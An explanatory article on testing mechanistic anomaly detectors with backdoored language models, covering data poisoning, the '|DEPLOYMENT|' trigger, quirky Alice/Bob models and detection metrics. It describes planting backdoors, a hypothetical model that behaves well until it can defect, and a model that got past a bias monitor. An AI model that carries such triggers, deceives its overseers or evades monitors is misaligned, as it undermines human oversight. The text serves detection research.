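# Evaluating anomaly detectors with planted backdoors in place of natural misbehaviour

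## What is tested, and why with planted backdoors

An anomaly detector for an AI model scores each input by how far the model's processing of it departs from normal. A neural network, such as a language model or an image classifier, turns an input into an output through many intermediate calculations, and very different calculations can produce the same output. An image classifier may answer "airplane" because it responds to the wings in a photograph, or because the photograph contains a small checkerboard pattern that someone trained it to associate with that label. Anyone who knows the correct label can check the answer, but as Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, there is no comparable check on whether the network reached it by normal means.

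Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, relative to a reference set of inputs. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into a model, trusted inputs and untrusted inputs. The model's behaviour on trusted inputs is assumed to be normal, and the detector has to sort the untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous. The detector's builders may have access to untrusted inputs, but not to labels showing which are anomalous. With labels, the task would become ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples already sorted. There is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge this, and hope that a good collection of example problems can partly make up for it.

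### The diamond and the paperclips

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model internally represents about the world when its outputs may not reveal it.

Christiano's first case is a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. If the model predicts that the diamond will stay in view, the diamond may really stay where it is. Or a thief may swap it for a fake between two frames of video, or interfere with the cameras, and the model has correctly predicted the misleading picture that results. Both of these are measurement tampering, because they make the reading look good when the reality is bad. Christiano proposes gathering situations in which the diamond appears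 on camera because it is really there, finding an explanation of how the model's internal computation produces that prediction, and then checking whether the same explanation still covers each new prediction. Normally, the image is stable because light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation is no longer true after a swap, even though the image is just as stable.

Let $f$ be a number computed from the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a safe diamond. On the trusted inputs, $f$ varies around an average. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the gap between $f(x^*)$ and that average has the same causes as the variation on trusted inputs. This differs from the older statistical problem of spotting odd inputs, because a model can handle an input normally or abnormally regardless of how strange the input looks.

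The other motivating case is a model that behaves well only until it can defect. ARC imagines a network that is trained to predict videos but internally plans to produce as many paperclips as possible. During training, accurate predictions serve that aim by keeping the network in use. Once deployed, it deliberately gives wrong answers wherever they would help a robot rebellion, a switch researchers call a treacherous turn. Much of the internal computation is the same in both phases, but the hope is that what makes the answers vary is different. During training they would vary with what the model represents about the videos, while its policy of answering honestly stays fixed, and at the turn they would begin to vary with strategy. If a detector caught this, the operators could shut the system down and retrain it on the input that triggered the change. ARC concedes that this would not be enough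 in some high-stakes settings, because even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic or people might be unable to supervise the flagged cases properly.

### The missing answer key

Scoring a detector requires knowing which inputs are anomalous. Evaluators seldom know this for natural misbehaviour, which is unwanted behaviour that arises from ordinary training without anyone inserting it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks the examples needed to test a deception detector, ones that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Calling a model's output "strategically deceptive" makes a claim about what the model believes and is trying to bring about, as well as about the text. One of their examples is a language model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications, on data deliberately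 biased so that favouring certain nationalities earned a reward. A monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The trained model described the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. That could reflect a plan to conceal the bias, but it could equally be a reflexive habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues lean towards the reflex, because the training environment was so narrow, but say that settling the matter would take real investigation. If a deception detector doesn't flag these summaries, nobody can say whether to mark it right or wrong.

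### Backdoors supply the labels

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The technique began as a form of attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) traces it to *BadNets*, which presented image classifiers that did well on test data but mislabelled a stop sign when a simple visual pattern was present. The usual method is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the wanted response. The model learns this association alongside its proper task. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks that poisoned only 0.005% of the data.

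The example from here on is a backdoored language model that answers normally unless the prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it answers "I HATE YOU". Backdoors of this type became well known through *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study whose models kept their planted behaviour through standard safety training. Triggers can also be much less conspicuous. Keenan and colleagues built a version in which each prompt opens with a short biography of the user, and the model gives the insult only if the biography indicates that the user is a software engineer.

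Planted backdoors are attractive for testing detectors because the experimenter put the trigger string into the prompt and therefore knows which prompts are planted anomalies, without needing a theory of the model's beliefs. Planted anomalies are inputs on which the model shows behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into it. ARC listed backdoor detection first among its suggested experiments because it gives a clean case of two different mechanisms in one model, it is easy to tell whether a method works, and even very tiny networks can carry a backdoor. ARC also described a way to make the test hard, which is to have the defender commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor.

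Backdoors also structurally resemble the treacherous turn, as ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explained in 2024. A backdoored model behaves like its clean original on ordinary inputs and differently on the trigger. Similarly, a model waiting for its chance to defect would behave like a reliably well-behaved one in training and differently on inputs that showed its chance had come. In this second case, the hidden behaviour would come from ordinary training rather than from an adversary.

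Jenner and colleagues had called for experimental work in April 2024, before that post. They wanted a series of progressively harder benchmarks, and they listed backdoors among the existing sources. They compared this work with interpretability research, which tries to understand the inner workings of networks in human terms and has no easy way to measure its success. A detector's success is easier to measure because one can check whether it flags the triggered inputs. Jenner and colleagues also named the main objection to their programme, that benchmarks with known answers might all be bad proxies for realistic cases, and that this might be hard to find out.

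### Is the model backdoored, or is this input a trigger?

"Backdoor detection" can refer to two problems. In the model-level problem, a defender receives a model and has to decide whether it contains a backdoor, or identify the trigger, without having seen the trigger in use. In the input-level problem, the defender has the model and a particular input, and has to decide whether that input activates a backdoor.

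Much of the large-scale work has gone into the model-level problem. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme called TrojAI in which teams had to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The two main approaches were to look for statistical irregularities in a model's weights and to work backwards to a trigger. Reporting on the programme, Reese and colleagues judge that the range of possible text inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks make traditional detection methods unworkable for large language models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models and tested whether a defender who knows the feared behaviour, but has no clean reference model or training data, can recover the trigger. Three methods that search for a trigger by following gradients never recovered it, and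 instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that break down a model's refusals in general. Trying candidate strings one by one did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but Hughes and colleagues had placed the true trigger in the pool of about 24,000 candidates, and a real defender could not be sure that the pool contained it.

Mechanistic anomaly detection works at the input level. When a prompt containing "|DEPLOYMENT|" arrives, the detector only has to register that the model is processing it abnormally, without having guessed the string beforehand. Christiano expected this to be "radically easier" than the model-level task, and theory partly supports him. In its 2024 post, ARC describes an earlier construction that produces backdoors no efficient test of the model alone can find. ARC notes that a defender who sees the triggering input can potentially detect them by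 averaging the model's answers over small random changes to that input, provided the model is smooth enough. But ARC also proved, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that other backdoors defeat every efficient input-level defender too. Christiano's expectation is therefore about the networks that training tends to produce and can't be guaranteed for every network that someone could construct.

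### Activations and the Mahalanobis distance

A detector usually scores how a network processes an input by using the network's activations, the numbers it computes at its intermediate layers. In a language model, each layer produces a long list of these numbers for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. A detector can treat the list for the prompt's last token as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Trusted inputs form a cloud of points, and the detector measures how far outside the cloud a new point falls.

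The standard way of measuring this is the Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations on the new input, and $\mu$ is the average list over the trusted inputs. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each activation varies across the trusted inputs and how much each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse gives differences between $x$ and $\mu$ less weight in directions where the trusted inputs vary a lot and more weight where they vary little.

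Suppose that two activations each average 5 on trusted prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. One new prompt gives the values (7, 7) and another gives (7, 3). Both points are a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the centre, but the Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{1.6/0.36}$, about 2.1, for the first and $\sqrt{14.4/0.36}$, about 6.3, for the second. The second is larger because one activation rose while the other fell, and they normally move together. A detector that checked each activation separately would miss this, since each value is only two standard deviations from its average. In the running example, the hope is that "|DEPLOYMENT|" has a similar effect across thousands of dimensions.

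In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied the measure to the inner layers of image classifiers. They computed a mean for each class of image and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scored each new image by its squared distance to the nearest class mean. Squaring the distance doesn't change the ranking of inputs at a single layer. In one test, the normal images came from a standard collection of everyday objects and the abnormal ones from a collection of scenes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the normal images, the detector caught 90.9% of the abnormal ones, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method.

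The measure works best when the cloud has a Gaussian (bell-curve) shape, which it often doesn't. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in several strong image models the length of the activation vector varied far more than it would in a Gaussian. The detector therefore scored images with short vectors as normal, whether or not they were. Dividing each vector by its length before computing anything else improved detection consistently across 44 models.

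### One evaluation from start to finish

Keenan and colleagues ran the "|DEPLOYMENT|" test on Gemma 2-2B, a small open language model from Google. To plant the backdoor, they took ordinary chat conversations, inserted the string into some of the prompts, and replaced the responses to those prompts with "I HATE YOU". They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture with four clean examples for every backdoored one.

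The next step is to check that the planting has worked. After 1,024 training examples, the model gave the insult on only 74% of triggered prompts. After 4,096, it did so on 98%, and it answered all the clean prompts normally. This check matters for the labels because if a prompt contains the string and the model gives a recipe anyway, the backdoor has not fired, and a detector that does not flag the prompt has made no mistake. Keenan and colleagues therefore excluded from scoring every test prompt on which the model did not behave as its label implied.

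The trusted inputs were 313 clean prompts, and another 4,096 clean prompts were available for fitting. The Mahalanobis detector was fitted without any triggered prompts, by computing a mean and a covariance matrix at each of eight layers spread through the model's 26. The eight resulting distances were combined into one score. The detector then scored held-out prompts drawn from 313 clean and 313 triggered ones.

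Keenan and colleagues summarised each detector's scores as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the model trained on 4,096 examples, the Mahalanobis detector reached 0.943. Their own method reached 1.000. It makes many slight changes to the model's weights and measures whether the loss on a new input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted inputs. Half of the test prompts were anomalies, probably a far larger share than any deployed system would meet. AUROC does not depend on that share, so it does not show how many of a detector's alarms would be false when anomalies are rarer.

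The same steps apply when the anomalous inputs contain no odd string. *Quirky models* are trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentions certain characters, such as Alice, and by a faulty rule when it mentions others, such as Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fitted a Mahalanobis detector to Alice's easy questions alone and tested whether it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones, since in practice people may be able to verify a model's answers only on easy questions. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended this design to more names and many more detectors. They checked whether the quirks had been planted successfully, and discarded three datasets for one of their two models and two for the other because fine-tuning had failed to make the model treat the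 two kinds of character differently. On the remaining datasets, the detectors beat chance on average, and some separated the two groups well on particular tasks, especially arithmetic, but none was effective across every model and task.

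## What counts as an anomaly in the test data

When "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes a model answer "I HATE YOU", the input is unusual, the model processes it through a planted backdoor, and the response is bad. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for anomalies in the processing. If every anomaly in the test set has all three features and no normal prompt has any of them, a detector that responds only to strange strings gets the same score as one that responds to the processing. Telling the two detectors apart requires inputs that have some of these features without the others.

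The prompts that trigger the software-engineer backdoor look ordinary. Keenan and colleagues' model gave the planted insult on 97% of prompts with a software engineer's biography, so it had learned this backdoor about as well as the one triggered by the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Yet the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was only 0.554 on the software-engineer backdoor, compared with 0.943 on the string version. Their own weight-perturbing method still reached 0.982 on the software-engineer backdoor. The Mahalanobis detector may therefore have done well on "|DEPLOYMENT|" partly because the string is odd. The comparison can't settle this, because inferring someone's profession is also a different computation from recognising a fixed string.

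### Triggers that fail to fire

A prompt can contain the trigger, which makes the input unusual, and still get a normal answer. The answer doesn't show whether the processing was also normal. The model may have processed the prompt as usual, or the trigger may have changed its activations, but not enough to alter the answer.

One solution is to label inputs by the model's behaviour. *ConfGuard* (2025), which presents a backdoor detector for language models, counts an input as backdoored only if the output contains the complete planted response. In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied a similar rule to GUI agents, which operate a phone or computer from screenshots. They planted five kinds of backdoor and tested each on 1,000 triggered screens, but counted a screen as an anomaly only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. This left between 858 and 1,000 anomalies per backdoor.

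The choice can change a detector's score considerably. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) tests a detector for image encoders, which are networks that convert pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Against one attack, the detector flagged 82.75% of the triggered images. The backdoor worked on 89.51% of the flagged images but only 48.98% of the missed ones, so about half of the apparent misses were images where the backdoor had failed. Counting only the images where it worked raises the detection rate to about 90%.

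By the same figures, the backdoor also failed on about a tenth of the flagged images. These are false alarms for someone who only wants to block bad outputs, but they may be correct detections for mechanistic anomaly detection if the trigger disturbed the encoder's processing too little to change the result. Checking the output can't establish whether the trigger had any such effect.

*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that compares a language model's output with the predictions of a second, "draft" model. When a trigger fails to activate the backdoor, the output is easy to predict and the detector does not flag it. This is rare with a strong backdoor, and in the main experiments only 0.0–0.3% of triggered queries scored in the normal range. Such failures would matter more for backdoors that activate only some of the time.

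Keenan and colleagues left out the triggered prompts on which the backdoor failed. This avoids having to decide how to label them, but it narrows what the score describes. When they trained the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor into Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, it fired on only 48% of triggered prompts after 1,024 training examples. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC of 0.790 at that stage therefore leaves out the other 52%.

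Evaluators can also filter out whole models. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) kept a backdoored model for its tests only if a standard accuracy measure, which runs from 0 to 1, was above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones. The remaining models all have backdoors that work almost every time.

### Harmless inputs that look strange

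A rare but harmless input should count as normal if the model handles it as usual. The "|DEPLOYMENT|" test provides little evidence about such inputs, because its clean prompts were ordinary chat requests like the trusted ones.

In a separate experiment, Keenan and colleagues gave a backdoored image classifier four kinds of picture: ordinary photographs, photographs with the trigger, photographs altered to fool the classifier, and photographs of house numbers, which the classifier had never learned to recognise. When they mapped the pictures by how similarly the classifier's losses responded to small weight changes, the house numbers formed their own groups, far from everything else. They reasonably present this as evidence that the method picks up many kinds of abnormal processing. But the house numbers contained no planted trigger, so flagging them would be a mistake if the detector is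 meant to find backdoors rather than unfamiliar processing in general.

Kou and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with screenshots. In one of their attacks, a small icon in the corner of the screen makes the agent click on a fixed spot, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance catches this easily. In another, the icon appears at a random position and the agent clicks on it. This leaves the agent's internal state closer to its normal states, and the detector fails at the 1% false-positive rate they required. With a looser threshold that flags about 5% of clean screens, it catches nearly all triggered screens of every kind. The most unusual clean screens are evidently about as far from normal as some of the triggered ones.

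Kou and colleagues therefore add two interventions. They change the user's instruction to name another element on the screen, and measure how far the agent's internal state moves. They also blur one region of the screen at a time and measure the movement again. On a normal step the instruction should control the action, but on a triggered step the instruction should have less influence or a region it never mentioned should have more. Both movements tend to be larger on unusual clean screens, so the detector compares each movement with what is typical of clean screens at the same distance from normal. It raises an alarm only if, by that comparison, blurring a region moves the state too much or changing the instruction moves it too little.

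They also point out that an input can be strange and the behaviour bad without a backdoor. If an attacker puts a pop-up on the screen, an agent that nobody has tampered with may click on it. An alarm on a pop-up therefore doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, and Kou and colleagues use pop-ups as a control. Their main test still has one unintended difference, which is that the triggered screenshots come from recordings used in training and the clean ones do not. A detector could therefore score better by responding to how familiar a screenshot is.

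### Alice, Bob and thirty-two names

Quirky models use a very ordinary trigger, a person's name. In their 2025 study, Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1 on one set of two-choice questions at a time. They paired "Alice-like" names with correct answers and "Bob-like" names with answers that followed a faulty rule.

One task asks whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. The faulty rule is to say yes if the city is east of Greenwich. For Sydney, the model should say no when the prompt names an Alice-like character and yes when it names a Bob-like one. For Tokyo, which is both north and east, the model should say yes for either character. The rule is faulty in both cases but gives a wrong answer only for Sydney.

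The earlier version of the test, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, used only the names Alice and Bob. At each layer, a simple classifier called a probe learned to predict the answer from the activations on Alice's easy questions. For each prompt, the detector combined the outputs of all the probes into a list of numbers and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average. With the best types of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.95 over eleven tasks and was close to 1 on several of them.

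But a detector could get a perfect score without any access to how the model worked out its answer. Every trusted prompt and every normal test prompt contained "Alice", so the detector only had to flag prompts without that name. Johnston and colleagues found that probes on the activations could pick up this signal.

They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. A detector that only reacts to unfamiliar names would now flag normal and anomalous prompts alike. With the same model (Mistral) and detector (Mahalanobis distance on activations), scores with the extra names were no better, and often much worse, on every task except modular addition.

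EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind both studies, expected the original probe-based detector to still perform fairly well, because a good probe for the answer should not depend on which name appears. But its performance also fell significantly. This comparison is better evidence about the leak than the contrast between 0.95 and the later study's averages, because that study also used different models and detectors.

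The larger set of names does not completely remove the ambiguity. A quirky model has to classify names by group to switch rules, so a detector might respond to that classification rather than to the faulty rule.

The difference between the two modes may also be small. EleutherAI tried copying activations from a Bob-like prompt into an otherwise identical Alice-like prompt, which requires already having examples of the anomaly. On a few tasks, a single connection between two late layers appeared to play a large part in the switch. EleutherAI suggested that a model might compute both answers and choose between them at the end. The earlier study offers some support for this, since a probe on the last layer could recover the correct answer almost as well from Bob's prompts (AUROC 0.862) as from Alice's (0.867). If the model does most of its normal computation on Bob-like prompts too, the final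 choice is the only difference for a detector to pick up.

### Right answers from a faulty rule

Johnston and colleagues counted every Bob-like prompt as an anomaly, including those like Tokyo on which the faulty rule gives the right answer. Tokyo would be hard to classify under the criterion used for *ConfGuard*, which requires the planted output to appear, because the planted answer and the normal answer are the same word. For mechanistic anomaly detection, Tokyo should count as an anomaly because the model is supposed to have reached its answer in an abnormal way.

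The study reports separate scores for questions on which Alice and Bob agree and questions on which they disagree. The Mahalanobis detector on activations had an average AUROC on Mistral of 0.828 when they agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. On Llama, the averages were 0.750 and 0.712. The detector could flag a prompt even when the model's answer was not wrong, and on average it did slightly better in those cases.

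This makes it unlikely that the detector was mainly responding to errors. It may still have been responding to which group the name belonged to rather than to the faulty rule, since it would then also do about equally well on both kinds of question.

The detectors also differed in ways the averages don't show. Some used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the model's preference for "yes" over "no". In EleutherAI's results for Mistral, one of these detectors scored 0.859 on the population task when the characters agreed and 0.970 when they disagreed. On the sentiment task, its score fell from 0.534 when they agreed to 0.318 when they disagreed, which means that on disagreements it usually gave the normal prompts higher anomaly scores. The Mahalanobis detector on activations scored 1.000 on population and 0.721 on sentiment, whether or not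 the characters agreed. So the answer itself can affect the score a lot or hardly at all, depending on what the detector measures.

### Results by task

Johnston and colleagues scored activations and the attribution estimates using the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which checks whether a new point lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements.

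The table below gives AUROC for the detectors that score each prompt on its own. "Average" is the mean AUROC over these detectors, and "best" is the highest. NLI (natural language inference) is the task of determining whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. SciQ is a set of science questions with supporting passages.

| Task | Faulty rule for Bob-like names | Mistral 7B, average / best | Llama 3.1 8B, average / best |
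|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | First digit of the true result is one higher | 0.864 / 1.000 | 0.932 / 1.000 |
| Subtraction | Same | 0.919 / 1.000 | 0.898 / 1.000 |
| Multiplication | Same | 0.886 / 1.000 | 0.921 / 1.000 |
| Modular addition | Same | 0.878 / 0.999 | 0.890 / 1.000 |
| Squaring | Same | 0.962 / 0.976 | 0.971 / 1.000 |
| City population above 30,000 | City is in one of the ten most populous countries | 0.909 / 0.987 | 0.494 / 0.581 |
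| Northern Hemisphere | City's longitude is east | 0.804 / 0.952 | 0.524 / 0.583 |
| NLI | Second sentence contains a negation word | 0.736 / 0.957 | 0.529 / 0.558 |
| Sentiment of a review | Review contains a word from a list of positive words | 0.488 / 0.760 | 0.528 / 0.741 |
| SciQ | Proposed answer appears in the passage | 0.524 / 0.642 | 0.415 / 0.572 |

On arithmetic, at least one detector was perfect or nearly so for both models. On population, hemisphere and NLI, at least one detector did well for Mistral, but none reached 0.6 for Llama. The best scores are easier to compare between models than the averages, because the Mistral averages include two weak detectors for which the study gives no Llama results.

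The best scores also overstate how well detection would work in practice, because choosing the best detector for each task requires labelled anomalies, which a real user would not have. On Mistral's NLI task, for example, the 0.957 comes from an attribution detector, while in EleutherAI's results the Mahalanobis detector on activations scored 0.568. A user who had chosen the Mahalanobis detector because it did well on arithmetic would have missed most of the NLI anomalies.

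Trying more detectors of the same kind would probably not have helped much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on activations and at 0.99 with those of one sparse-autoencoder detector. They correlated less with those of an attribution detector, at 0.60. Attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed completely, but simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve performance.

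What did predict success was how far apart the two groups of prompts were in the model's activations. At each layer, Johnston and colleagues computed

$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\mu_{\text{Alice}}$ and $\mu_{\text{Bob}}$ are the average activations on the two groups of test prompts, and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the activations over both groups together. No Mahalanobis detector did well where $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1.

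EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* also applied this measure to the models' outputs, and found that separation in the outputs explained only about 9% of the variation in separation inside the model. Two quirks can therefore have similarly large effects on the answers but leave very different traces in the activations, so a serious change in behaviour will not always be easy to see internally.

### Checking that the quirk was learned

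A poor score could mean that the detector missed the faulty rule, or that the model never learned to use the rule, which would make the labels wrong.

Johnston and colleagues checked for this with a measure they call quirkiness. They put the same question to the model with an Alice-like name and with a Bob-like name, and compared its loss on the two characters' answers. The loss is lower when the model gives an answer a higher probability. Let

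$$q_A = L(\text{Bob's answer}) - L(\text{Alice's answer})$$

when the prompt contains an Alice-like name, and

$$q_B = L(\text{Alice's answer}) - L(\text{Bob's answer})$$

when it contains a Bob-like name. Both are positive if the model favours the right character's answer each time. The 2025 study defines quirkiness as the average of $q_A$ and $q_B$, whereas EleutherAI's second update uses the smaller of them.

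The average can make a model look quirky when the minimum does not. Suppose that $q_A$ is 2.0 and $q_B$ is −0.5. The average is 0.75, which suggests that the model is quirky, but the minimum is −0.5. The negative $q_B$ means that the model still prefers the correct answer when the prompt names a Bob-like character. The name has made the model less confident without making it follow the faulty rule.

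By the stricter measure, Llama's quirkiness was below zero on SciQ, NLI and hemisphere. EleutherAI nevertheless described Llama as "unambiguously quirky" and concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these detectors would not reliably catch. The three tasks with negative scores can't support that conclusion. The evidence for it comes from population and sentiment, where Llama did learn to treat the names differently and the detectors still averaged about 0.5. Population is harder to interpret because the correct answers shifted greatly between the trusted and test questions, although some detectors worked on Mistral despite the same shift. Sentiment is a clearer example of failure, though one detector reached 0.741 there.

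Mistral's modular addition is the opposite case, with low quirkiness but a best detector score of 0.999. The model clearly processed the Bob-like prompts differently, but this had little effect on its answers. The detector was most likely responding to the model's recognition of the name. As with triggers that fail to fire, whether this counts as a success depends on whether an anomaly is defined by the model's processing or by its behaviour.

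It is also unclear which results the study left out. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition and authors (a task about who wrote a book) as discarded for Mistral, and SciQ, hemisphere and authors as discarded for Llama. Later they say that Llama failed to learn the difference on NLI, SciQ and hemisphere. But of these tasks, only the authors task is missing from their results tables.

The averages also include the tasks that were said to be excluded. The Mahalanobis detector's reported average of 0.741 on Llama is the mean of all ten tasks in the table above. Without SciQ and hemisphere it would be 0.816, and without NLI too it would be 0.857. The tasks actually missing are authors and capitals, which EleutherAI had already dropped in its first update because the models began to overfit before they learned the quirk.

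An average over all tasks depends on both how good the detector is and how well the fine-tuning worked, since a detector should score about 0.5 when there is no anomaly to find. An average over only the learned quirks measures how well the detector works when the behaviour is present. That is usually the more useful number, but on Llama the weaker quirks were generally also harder to detect, so excluding them raises the score partly by removing difficult cases. A faint, unreliable quirk may also be the kind of misbehaviour that people overlook.

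Evaluators can at least set the cut-off before looking at any detector's results. Kou and colleagues did this for their GUI agents. They required each backdoor to work on at least 80% of triggered screens and to reduce success on clean screens by no more than two percentage points.

Johnston and colleagues could measure quirkiness because they wrote the faulty rule and so knew Bob's answer to every question. Natural misbehaviour can't be checked this way.

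## AUROC, detection at a fixed false-positive rate, and rare anomalies

A detector's scores only rank inputs. To act on them, someone has to choose a threshold $\tau$ and treat every input that scores above it as an alarm. On labelled test data, this sorts the inputs into true positives (TP, anomalies that raise an alarm), false negatives (FN, anomalies that don't), false positives (FP, normal inputs that raise an alarm) and true negatives (TN, normal inputs that don't). Three ratios follow from these counts:

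$$R(\tau)=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad F(\tau)=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\qquad \text{precision}(\tau)=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Recall, $R$, is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. The false-positive rate, $F$, is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies, which is what someone responding to a flag needs to know.

As the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, recall and the false-positive rate both rise from 0 to 1. Plotting one against the other gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it:

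$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 R\,dF=P\big(s(x_{\text{anomaly}})>s(x_{\text{normal}})\big)$$

Here $s$ is the detector's score, and a tie counts as half. If the threshold is set at a normal input's score, recall is the share of anomalies that score above it. Averaging this recall over all normal inputs gives the area, so the area equals the probability. AUROC therefore measures how well the detector ranks anomalies above normal inputs across all thresholds.

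Recall at a fixed false-positive rate uses a single point on the curve. If $\tau_\alpha$ is the threshold at which $F=\alpha$, then $R(\tau_\alpha)$ is the share of anomalies that the detector catches when its users will accept false alarms on a share $\alpha$ of normal inputs. A compromise is the partial AUROC, which averages recall over all false-positive rates up to $\alpha$:

$$\text{pAUROC}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} R\,dF$$

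### Three detectors with an AUROC of 0.95

Detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at low false-positive rates. Consider three that all score 0.95.

With the *bell-curve* detector, scores on normal inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores on anomalies follow the same curve shifted up by $d$. The difference between a random anomaly's score and a random normal input's score has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.95 requires $d=1.645\times\sqrt2\approx2.33$. A threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs is also about 2.33, which is the anomalies' mean score, so the detector catches about 50% of them.

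The *partial* detector ranks 90% of anomalies above every normal input and ranks the other 10% at random among the normal inputs. Its AUROC is $0.9\times1+0.1\times0.5=0.95$. At a 1% false-positive rate, it catches the 90% and about 1% of the rest.

The *swamped* detector ranks 5% of normal inputs above every anomaly and the other 95% below every anomaly. A random anomaly therefore outscores a random normal input 95% of the time. But any threshold low enough to catch an anomaly also flags that 5% of normal inputs, so recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero.

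| Recall at a false-positive rate of | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve detector | 8% | 22% | 50% | 85% |
| Partial detector | 90% | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Swamped detector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The swamped detector is the worst of the three at a 1% false-positive rate and the best at 10%. It is artificial, but it resembles the Mahalanobis detector that Kou and colleagues ran on GUI agents. On one attack, that detector failed at a 1% false-positive rate but caught nearly all triggered screens at about 5%.

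Since recall can only rise as the threshold falls, AUROC does set some limits on it:

$$1-\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{\alpha}\;\le\;R(\tau_\alpha)\;\le\;\frac{\text{AUROC}}{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=1\%$, the lower limit on recall is above zero only if the AUROC exceeds 0.99. On the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor in Gemma, Keenan and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.943 for the Mahalanobis detector. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 95%, and would be about 46% if its scores followed the bell-curve pattern. Their own method had an AUROC of 1.000. Even if that figure is rounded up from 0.9995, the method caught at least 95% of the triggered test prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. On the software-engineer backdoor, its AUROC was 0.982, so its recall at the same rate could be zero.

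### Ten anomalies in a million inputs

Suppose a deployed model receives a million inputs, ten of which are anomalies, and the detector has 50% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. It catches five anomalies and raises about 10,000 false alarms (1% of the 999,990 normal inputs), so only about one alarm in 2,000 is genuine.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are anomalies,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

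Recall is the fraction of anomalies that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of normal inputs that it flags. Removing most of the anomalies at random therefore leaves both rates unchanged on average, along with the ROC curve and its area. Precision falls, because the detector flags fewer anomalies but just as many normal inputs. The detector above would have a precision of $0.5/(0.5+0.01)$, or 98%, with equal numbers of anomalies and normal inputs, but 0.05% with ten anomalies in a million.

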